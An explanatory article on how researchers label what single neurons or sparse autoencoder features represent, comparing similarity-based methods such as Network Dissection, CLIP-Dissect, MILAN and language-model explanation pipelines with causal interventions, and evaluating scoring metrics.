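# Similarity-based and causal methods for explaining what a single neuron represents

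## What does it mean to say that a neuron represents a concept?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. One common function keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly measuring the network's errors on example data and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce those errors.

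Training of this kind gives no neuron a meaning. Once it is over, anyone with access to the network can read every activation exactly and still have no idea what a given neuron is for. Post-hoc explanation is the attempt to find out afterwards, by studying the finished network. (Designers can also assign a concept to each neuron of a layer before training, but they then usually need training data that carries labels for those concepts.)

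A concept, here, is a property that people can name, such as "snow" or "plural subject". To compare a concept with a neuron, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats both as functions of the same input. The neuron is a function f(x) that gives an activation for each input x. The concept is a function c(x) that gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that x has the property; for images that people have annotated by hand, it is 1 or 0. Researchers then pick a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, and record f and c on it. In many image networks, researchers usually treat a convolutional filter as one neuron. The filter is a small pattern detector that slides across the picture and produces a grid of activations, which researchers either keep or reduce to a single number, such as its maximum.

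### Three claims in one sentence

"This neuron represents snow" can mean that the neuron is active when snow is present, that adding snow to an input activates the neuron, or that the neuron's activation changes what the network outputs. People easily confuse these meanings because all three are true in the examples that first come to mind.

Different meanings of "represents" can give different answers about the same neuron, as a toy example shows. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) illustrates shortcuts with a well-known failure, in which networks may tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose the probing dataset contains only photographs of wolves on snow and huskies on grass, and consider three neurons. Neuron A is active when there is a wolf. Neuron B is active when there is snow and no wolf. Neuron C is active when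 there is no wolf, and it is the only one of the three that feeds into the network's score for "husky".

| Neuron | Wolf on snow | Husky on grass | Same husky, snow pasted in | Weight on the "husky" score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A is active on every snowy photograph and no others, so it matches "snow" perfectly. But it stays at zero when snow is pasted under a husky, and it has no effect on the output. Neuron B never fires on the probing dataset, so a search for neurons that match snow would miss it. Adding snow to a picture does activate it, at least when the picture has no wolf, so the choice of starting picture matters. Neuron C fires only where snow is absent, and adding snow doesn't change its activation, but setting it to zero lowers the score for "husky".

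Neuron C also shows a weakness in the claim about output, which, as stated, is not specific to snow. Many neurons change a network's output. To call one of them a snow neuron because of its effect on the output, one has to show that the effect is the kind that snow would cause.

### Two families of methods

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of the field, divides the methods for explaining single neurons into two families. Similarity-based methods record a neuron's activations on inputs whose concepts are known and pick the concept that fits them best. The best-known example is Network Dissection, an image method from 2017. Causal methods change either the input or the neuron's activation and measure the effect. Some change the concept in the input and measure the neuron's activation, for example by deleting a word from a phrase and measuring how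 far the activation falls. Others change the activation and measure how likely the network is to produce the concept in its output.

Each family of methods tests one of the three claims. Similarity-based methods test whether the neuron is active when the concept is present, input interventions test whether adding the concept activates the neuron, and neuron interventions test whether the activation changes the output. Lee and colleagues describe all of them as explaining the concept a neuron represents, so a reader who sees only the label cannot tell which claim the method tested.

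A method is causal if it involves an intervention. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which one event depends on another if it would have happened with the other and would not have happened without it. Because a neuron sits between input and output, researchers can change the input and measure the effect on the neuron, or change the neuron and measure the effect on the output. Much early work changed only inputs. According to Mueller and colleagues, current work mostly changes components inside the network to find the ones through which an input produces its output.

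Correlation is weaker than causation. Two things correlate when knowing one helps predict the other. This can happen because a third thing is related to both, which statisticians call confounding. In the toy dataset, the confounding came from where the photographers found their animals. An intervention sets one thing directly and leaves the rest alone, so its relation to the third thing no longer matters.

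### A chest X-ray neuron with the wrong label

Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case where the difference could harm a patient. A network predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, and an explanation method attributes the prediction to a neuron it labels "lung opacity", the cloudy white area that pneumonia can cause on an X-ray. The neuron actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. A clinician who reads the label may conclude that the network found disease in the lungs and treat the patient accordingly.

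Such a mistake is easy to make with real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of films were labeled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of test films from each, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. By the paper's counts, a neuron that fired on every Mount Sinai film and no NIH film, whatever the lungs looked like, would be active on 91% of the pneumonia films and only 20% of the others.

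They also showed that networks use this. They built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different splits of the cases between the two hospitals, then measured how often the networks ranked a film with pneumonia above one without. When both hospitals had equal rates, the score was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from a third. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the score rose to 0.899 on new films from the first two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on films from the third.

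A careful person looking through the films that activate the imaginary neuron would notice that two thirds of them show no pneumonia. But the overlap can be complete. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many COVID-19 detectors were trained on data in which every positive film came from one source and every negative film from another. Comparing activations with labels on such films cannot distinguish a neuron that represents the disease from one that represents the source.

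An input intervention would expose the wrong label. We could paint out the marking, leaving the lungs untouched, and check whether the neuron's activation falls, then copy the marking onto a clear film from another source and check whether the activation rises. A new probing dataset in which markings and disease are uncorrelated would also help, if one exists. Switching the neuron off would not help, because the network relies on the neuron whether it tracks opacity or the marking, so the pneumonia score would drop in either case.

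DeGrave and colleagues tested whole networks by swapping the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and they changed significantly more than when random patches of the same size were swapped. Researchers now look inside networks for this reliance on irrelevant cues. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) scores individual neurons by how well they detect artefacts such as pacemakers, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) discusses a collapsed-lung detector whose positive training cases all had chest drains.

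The closest thing to the hypothetical neuron in recent work is an attention head, a larger component that sets how much each part of an image contributes to the next step of the computation. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head that gave the top-left corner more than twice the weight it gave the centre in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. That corner often contains text. Covering it with a grey block failed as a test because the block's high contrast drew the head's attention. When they filled the corner with realistic tissue texture instead, attention to it fell in 158 of the 200 X-rays.

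Then they silenced the head in a network trained to diagnose chest disease. The diagnosis changed in 10 of 200 films, and no more often in the films where the head had favoured the corner (4.9%) than in the rest (5.2%). Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same signal. That may be right, but the results are equally consistent with a classifier that does not depend on the text. They also first measured the head in a general-purpose image network, but silenced it in versions that others had trained further on X-rays. Either way, changing the input altered what the head did, but removing the head had no effect on the output that anyone could tie to the text.

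### Encoded and used

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, distinguish between information that is encoded and information that is used. Information about a concept is encoded if the activations carry it, so that a separately trained classifier, called a probe, can recover the concept from them. It is used if the network's output depends on it. Information can be encoded without being used, just as a wall thermometer encodes a room's temperature even if it isn't connected to the boiler.

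They compared three ways of ranking the 768 neurons that a multilingual language model uses to represent each word, by how strongly each neuron relates to a grammatical attribute such as tense or gender. To measure what the top-ranked neurons encode, they trained probes on those neurons alone. To measure how much the model uses them, they shifted the same neurons from their average value for one label towards their average for another, and counted how often the predicted word changed only in that attribute, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept".

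The ranking that did best in the probing test with few neurons did worse here than a plain ranking by difference in averages, which had usually done worse in probing. For Spanish singular and plural in the last layer, shifting 80 neurons chosen by the plain ranking produced the intended change in 40% of predictions, while shifting 140 chosen by the other ranking produced it in 16%. Some of that lead may come from the set-up, since the shift is built from the difference in averages and the plain ranking picks the neurons where that difference is largest. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction, between "representation formation" and "representation use", and repeats that probing alone cannot establish use.

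### Why philosophers ask for more than correlation

Philosophers have long been unwilling to call something a representation merely because it correlates with something else, partly because correlation is too common. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Correlation also doesn't settle what is being represented. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, and their activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and bits of texture.

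A more serious problem is that correlation alone can't determine when a neuron misrepresents its input. Suppose a neuron fires for both snow and white bedsheets. Its activity correlates better with "snow or white bedsheets" than with "snow", and under the broader description none of its responses are errors. To say instead that the neuron represents snow and responds to bedsheets in error, we need some further fact, such as what the rest of the network does with the activation or what training selected the neuron for.

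Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria: the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. She includes the third because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. For example, a language model might reject the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation works only if the model can misrepresent a word's part of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps criteria similar to the first two but drops misrepresentation, on the ground that it doesn't help determine whether something is a representation in the first place.

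Freiesleben argues that for part of a network to represent a concept, it must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing that part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, but he doubts that they store them in single neurons, because the neurons that supposedly represent a concept often match it only weakly and do not play its role in the prediction.

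## How do similarity-based methods label a neuron?

All similarity-based methods follow the same recipe. After recording the neuron's activations f(x) on the probing dataset, researchers give every candidate concept c a score, sim(f, c), that is high when the activations are large where the concept is present and small where it is absent. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label:

label = the concept c with the largest sim(f, c)

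Some concept always scores highest, even if the neuron responds to nothing that people have a name for, so researchers may also set a minimum score. A neuron that responds to zebras cannot get the label "zebra" if that concept is not on the list of candidates. Later methods have mostly tried to lengthen the list and to find easier ways to work out which inputs contain which concept.

### Network Dissection

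For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five collections of images that people had already labelled into one dataset, Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

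The method measures how well the area where a neuron is active matches the area with a given label:

1. Run every picture x through the network and keep the neuron's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold T that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counting every position in every picture. Each neuron gets its own threshold, so neurons with generally large activations have no advantage.
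3. Stretch each grid to the size of the labeled picture, because the grid is coarser, and fill in the values between the original points by interpolation. The pixels where the stretched activation reaches T form the neuron's mask, M(x).
4. Compare M(x) with L(x), the pixels that carry the label c, across the whole dataset.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

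The bars denote the number of pixels. The numerator totals the pixels in both areas, and the denominator totals the pixels in at least one. Both sums leave out pictures that have no label of the same category as c, so that pictures nobody checked for textures don't lower a texture's score. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for c if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest IoU.

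Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, 3,000 pixels are labelled "snow", and 800 pixels are in both groups. Together the two groups cover 1,000 + 3,000 − 800 = 3,200 pixels, so the IoU is 800/3,200 = 0.25, well above the cut-off.

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they showed people 15 pictures, highlighted the regions that most activated it, and asked whether a phrase described most of these regions. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attributed to Broden's limited range of colours and textures. The test covered only neurons for which people had already agreed on a description (194 of the 256 in the last layer), so the acceptance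 rate for a neuron picked at random would probably be lower.

They also found that what neurons detect depends on the layer and on the training task. In a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give colour descriptions to 36 of the 57 describable neurons in AlexNet's first layer, and object descriptions to 114 of the 194 in its last. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising many things in it. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors.

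The most important experiment tested whether single neurons are special. The activations of a layer's 256 neurons define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Bau and colleagues rotated the axes at random, so that each new "neuron" was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it and produce the same outputs. After the rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. It should have stayed the same if concepts were equally easy to find in every direction.

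### Are the scores too low?

Freiesleben is impressed by the paper's story but not by its numbers. Even the best example neurons in the paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3. He calls the cut-off of 0.04 "surprisingly low" and notes that the paper doesn't explain it. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of neurons pass the cut-off for any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts have a detector, while up to 37 neurons share the label "airplane".

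Part of the problem is the formula. The threshold limits the active area to about 0.5% of all positions, so a neuron cannot score well on a concept that covers a much larger area. If "sky" covers 5% of all pixels, a neuron that is active only on sky can have an IoU of at most about 0.5/5 = 0.1. In the snow example, the IoU is only 0.25 even though 80% of the active pixels show snow. A low score can also be far above chance. A neuron active on a random 0.5% of pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025 with a concept that also covers 0.5%, which is a sixteenth of the cut-off.

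Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank. The rotation experiment is better evidence, because the rotated neurons had the same 1,197 chances to pass the same cut-off. If 0.04 were easy to reach by luck, the rotated neurons would have passed about as often as the real ones.

This supports the claim that neurons line up with concepts better than random mixtures do, but it gives much less support to any particular label. With 1,000 active pixels and 3,000 snow pixels, an overlap of 154 pixels is enough to pass the cut-off, so a "snow detector" could have about 85% of its active area on things other than snow. The 37 airplane neurons are also evidence against the view that the network keeps each concept in one neuron. The cut-off works for comparing networks, which is what Bau and colleagues mostly used it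 for, but someone who wants to rely on one neuron's label should look at its score, and possibly at a different kind of score.

### Labels without outlines

Adding a new concept by hand takes a lot of work, because someone has to outline it in many pictures. A 2020 version of Network Dissection used a segmentation network to outline objects automatically, but it could only use concepts that the segmentation network had learned. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no outlines. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the text belongs to the picture. CLIP can therefore estimate how well almost any word fits almost any picture.

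CLIP-Dissect takes a set of unlabeled pictures and a list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. It uses CLIP to build a table with a row for each picture and a column for each word, where each entry measures how well the word fits the picture. It then averages the neuron's grid of activations for each picture into one number and looks for the word whose column best matches those numbers.

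Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, works badly here, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the neuron. Oikarinen and Weng got better results by concentrating on the set B of pictures that activate the neuron most:

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

Here p(t | B) is the probability that the word t fits all the pictures in B, calculated by multiplying CLIP's probabilities for the individual pictures. The second term, p(t), is the average of the same quantity over the other neurons' top pictures, and λ sets its weight. Subtracting this term penalises words that would fit almost any neuron. In the preferred version, the top 100 pictures count slightly less the lower they rank, and all other pictures are ignored.

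Oikarinen and Weng checked the labels on the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class and the right answer is known. When the candidates were the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, their score picked the right name for 95% of the neurons, compared with 16% for cosine similarity on the same pictures. On a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 58% of 267 neurons and Network Dissection for 44%, although only Network Dissection used the human labels. Neurons deeper inside a network have no known right answer, so Oikarinen and Weng rated the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons and judged 65.5% of the labels a good match.

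CLIP's similarity scores can supply a label for a concept that appears in none of the probing pictures. CLIP-Dissect presents this as a strength, but it also seems a reason for caution. The method labeled neurons in an ImageNet classifier using pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. It still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons, and it identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This helps when the label is right, but someone checking the label against the probing dataset would find no example of it.

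CLIP-Dissect also has trouble with some simple patterns, because it averages the grid and so loses where in the picture the neuron was active. Many neurons take more than one word to describe. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that is active on grass near animals but not on grass alone. The paper's method, MILAN, writes a short description instead of choosing from a list.

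MILAN represents a neuron by 15 pictures that activate it strongly, with the active regions marked. Call this set E. It then looks for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more likely d becomes once one has seen E:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The first term comes from an image-captioning network, which estimates how likely a person is to describe these regions as d. The second comes from a small language model, which estimates how likely a person is to use d for any neuron at all. Without the second term, MILAN would choose vague descriptions too often. Suppose the captioner gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.06, but people use the first for one neuron in 20 and the second for one in 2,000. The pictures make "animals" twice as likely and "grass near animals" 120 times as likely, so MILAN chooses the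 longer description. Hernandez and colleagues multiply the second term by 0.2, because at full strength it penalizes ordinary words such as "the" and produces broken sentences. They also search only among 50 descriptions to which the captioner gives a high probability.

Both models had to learn from examples, so Hernandez and colleagues paid people to describe about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three people per neuron. On networks left out of MILAN's training, its descriptions were closer to the human ones than Network Dissection's labels. For example, on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.35 for similarity to the human descriptions and Network Dissection scored 0.25. Captioning without the second term scored 0.27. MILAN made odd mistakes on unfamiliar pictures, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

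Each paper reports that its own method beats the earlier ones. Oikarinen and Weng found MILAN's descriptions often too generic or wrong, but their main numerical test used last-layer neurons, whose correct labels are short class names, and this suits their method because it outputs single words. Hernandez and colleagues measured how close labels were to full human descriptions, the kind of text MILAN learned from, so their test suits MILAN.

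### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Text has no regions to outline, and the possible concepts include grammar, topic, tone and the exact wording of what came before. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used a language model to propose the concept and then used a language model again to test it. They applied this method to all 307,200 neurons they counted in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method has three steps.

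The researchers ran tens of thousands of short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word). For each neuron, they gave GPT-4, a much larger model, the excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation written next to each token, and asked it for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

**Simulate.** They gave GPT-4 the explanation and new excerpts, without the activations, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token.

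**Score.** They computed the correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a over all tokens:

r = Σ (a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[ Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (s − s̄)² ]

The barred letters are averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so GPT-4 has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

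This method follows the recipe at the start of the section, with GPT-4's predictions in place of c(x), but it doesn't score every candidate. GPT-4 generates one explanation, or a few in succession, and may never generate a better one.

Bills and colleagues considered a causal test the better standard. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that this test replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much GPT-2's output changes. Most of the published scores are correlations because running the causal test widely would have taken too much compute and correlation was a reasonable substitute.

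The scores were mostly low. OpenAI's announcement reports just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total, and describes most of them as not very interesting. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, even on a test set that included the excerpts with the highest activations. Scores fell in later layers and in larger networks. They rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, but explanations written by people still scored higher than GPT-4's.

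When Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for mixtures of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well, the average score rose to 0.718. Some rise was certain because they chose the mixtures to maximise the score, but one this large suggests that weak explanations were only part of the problem and that single neurons are often the wrong thing to describe. For neurons with good scores, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations.

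### What pipelines do in 2025 and 2026

The standard approach is still to explain units with a language model and score the explanations, though GPT-4 and GPT-2 XL are now old models. The clearest change is that researchers have shifted from explaining neurons to explaining sparse autoencoder features, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) describe in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each number, or feature, stands for one concept. A feature has one activation per token, as a neuron does, so the same labeling methods work on it.

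*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open pipeline that replaces GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download. The pipeline gives the model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, as normal text with the active tokens highlighted. Paulo and colleagues draw the passages from the whole range of activations, because explanations based only on the strongest ones described those well but missed the rest. However, sampling evenly from every level of activation sometimes produced explanations too broad to mean much.

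The probing dataset still limits what anyone can label. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, on average 15% of the features never activated on a 10-million-token sample of web text, compared with 1% on text closer to the autoencoder's training data.

Paulo and colleagues also changed the scoring, mostly replacing simulation with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model reads the explanation and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some of the passage's tokens are marked, and the model judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. These questions suit features that are zero almost everywhere, because predicting them mostly means predicting whether they are active at all.

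They also address a weakness of simulation. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" has high recall, because every activation is on "stop", but low precision, because most uses of "stop" do not activate the feature. A simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. Detection can catch the error if the test includes passages where "stop" appears but the feature is inactive.

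Some projects still use simulation. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, offers an open model with 8 billion parameters that it trained to simulate activations. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, still shows labels made with OpenAI's prompt format, now using the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Other work has lengthened the explaining step. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to split a neuron's explanation into separate meanings and revise each one after checking it against the neuron's activations.

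High scores on the newer tests can be misleading. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of a small GPT-2 model. The pipeline had trimmed most active passages so that the token with the strongest activation was in the middle. As a result, the middle token was nearly always marked in active passages and almost never in inactive ones. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the explanation, had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code because Neuronpedia had not stored them.

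OpenAI's original data has a similar flaw. Its files list each neuron's strongest excerpts first, and a rule that predicts activity in the first five had a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. The language models may not have relied on such shortcuts, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few Neuronpedia items where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. The explanations do carry information. On ordinary text cut at random points, one commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right explanation, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. But a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing how a rule that ignores the explanation would score on the same test.

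### Cost and access

For image networks, getting the concept labels takes the most effort. Oikarinen and Weng timed several methods on five layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, using one graphics processor. Their times exclude the human work of outlining or describing pictures.

| Method | What it needs besides the network | Time for five layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network Dissection | Pictures with outlined concepts | More than 4 hours |
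| MILAN | Pictures, plus a captioner trained on 60,000 human descriptions | 55 minutes 30 seconds |
| CLIP-Dissect | Unlabeled pictures, a word list and CLIP | 3 minutes 50 seconds |

For language models, the main cost is running the models that write and score the explanations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the cost for 1.5 million features at about $200,000 with earlier methods and closed models, and about $1,300 with Paulo and colleagues' pipeline. At those rates, explaining 307,200 units, the number of neurons in GPT-2 XL, would cost about $41,000 with the earlier methods and under $300 with the pipeline. Detection and fuzzing use about a fifth as many tokens as simulation.

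Shorter prompts help as well. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) replaced OpenAI's list of tokens and activations with plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. Explanations by the weaker model GPT-3.5 improved, and those by GPT-4 scored about the same.

All these methods need the network's internal activations, so an outsider who can only send prompts to a company's model and read the replies cannot use them. They do not need the network's original training data or any changes to the network. The helper model can be closed, although Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as their simulator because OpenAI's interface did not reveal the model's token probabilities. A yes-or-no test can work without those probabilities.

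## How can one tell whether the best-matching label is right?

The highest-scoring label can still be wrong. The scoring formula may favour the wrong kind of label, or the probing dataset may be too small or unusual for the result to hold on other inputs.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that almost every published way of checking a label compares two lists of numbers. The activation vector lists the neuron's activation f(x) for every input in the probing dataset, and the concept vector lists c(x) for the same inputs. A formula called the metric turns the two lists into one score. The comparison has the same form whether the concept vector comes from annotators, crowd workers or another model, and whether each entry stands for a whole picture, a pixel or a token.

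The human checks of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect used only the pictures that activate a neuron most. These checks roughly measure recall, the share of activating inputs that contain the concept. The judges never see pictures that contain the concept but leave the neuron inactive, so such pictures cannot lower the score.

### A neuron that responds to pets

Take six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active on the first three. The right label is "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues compare it with three others:

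| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the three pictures that activate the neuron show dogs, so "dog" has a recall of 2/3. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the neuron. Both dog pictures activate it, so "dog" has a precision of 1. "Animal" fits all three activating pictures but also three that don't activate the neuron, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/6.

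Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and it would do the same for a label as empty as "picture". Precision has the opposite fault, since any label that picks out only some of the activating pictures scores 1. IoU falls with either kind of error, and only "pet" gets full marks. (Some papers, including the one by Yan and colleagues, swap the names of recall and precision, because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept instead of treating the label as a prediction about the neuron.)

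### Spoiling a good label

The pets example suggests testing any metric by making a label that fits worse and checking that the score falls. In the missing-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues randomly change about half of the 1s in the concept vector to 0s, which makes the label too specific. In the extra-labels test, they change enough 0s to 1s to double the number of 1s, which makes the label too general. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. This is an easy standard to meet, and they treat passing as necessary but not sufficient.

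They ran both tests on real neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that match a concept exactly. Five of the 18 metrics passed throughout:

- correlation;
- cosine similarity, which is correlation without first subtracting each list's average;
- IoU;
- the F1 score, which averages precision and recall in a way that punishes a low value of either, and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU;
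- AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for counting a concept as present changes.

Eleven metrics failed at least one test. Two gave unclear results. One of those two is a version of the score CLIP-Dissect uses to choose labels, and it can pass or fail depending on λ.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs contain a concept and the neuron is active on exactly those 10. Deleting five of the labels lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5 and correlation from 1 to 0.71. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and label agree, drops only to 0.9995, because they still agree on the 9,990 inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive. AUROC, the chance that a random input labelled with the concept activates the neuron more than a random input without the label, drops only to 0.99975, because just five of the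 9,995 inputs without the label activate the neuron. When the simulated concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test. But many neurons respond to rare concepts, and sparse autoencoders are trained to have features that are rarely active.

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories in place of random additions and got nearly identical results. This addresses the possible objection that errors in real labels aren't random.

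They also tested the metrics on neurons whose function researchers already know, mostly neurons in a classifier's last layer. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings outscored the incorrect ones. A perfect metric gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0. The table shows this result beside the share of real neurons for which each metric detected the spoiled labels.

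| Metric | Notices missing labels | Notices extra labels | Known neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |

Correlation does best overall. Cosine similarity is close behind, but adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations changes the score, which seems undesirable in a measure of what the neuron responds to. Precision nearly matches IoU on the known neurons despite failing the missing-labels test, so a metric that fails a test can still be useful alongside others. Neurons in hidden layers may behave differently from those in the last layer.

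### Why sampling from the top inflates scores

Computing correlation over a whole dataset is expensive when a person or a language model has to fill in the concept vector. Bills and colleagues therefore scored explanations of GPT-2's neurons on a mix of random excerpts and the excerpts that activate the neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version of this "top-and-random" sampling, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 chosen at random. With this sampling, correlation detected extra labels for only 60% of neurons, down from 99.9%, and its score on known neurons fell from 0.877 to 0.661, slightly below recall's.

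For example, suppose 2% of inputs contain snow and a neuron is active on a tenth of those, perhaps only the ones with ski tracks. Over the whole dataset, the correlation between the neuron and "snow" is about 0.31. Now take a sample of the 25 inputs that activate the neuron most and 25 random ones. All 25 top inputs contain snow. The label fails only on snowy inputs where the neuron is inactive, which make up only 1.8% of the dataset. There is about a 64% chance that the random inputs include none of these, in which case the correlation is 1 and the sample contains no evidence that the label is too general.

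A predictor can also score higher on the mixture by distinguishing the top excerpts from the rest. Chen's rule of predicting activity in the first five excerpts exploited this in OpenAI's data. A predictor that assigns every token its excerpt's true average activation scored higher still, averaging 0.288.

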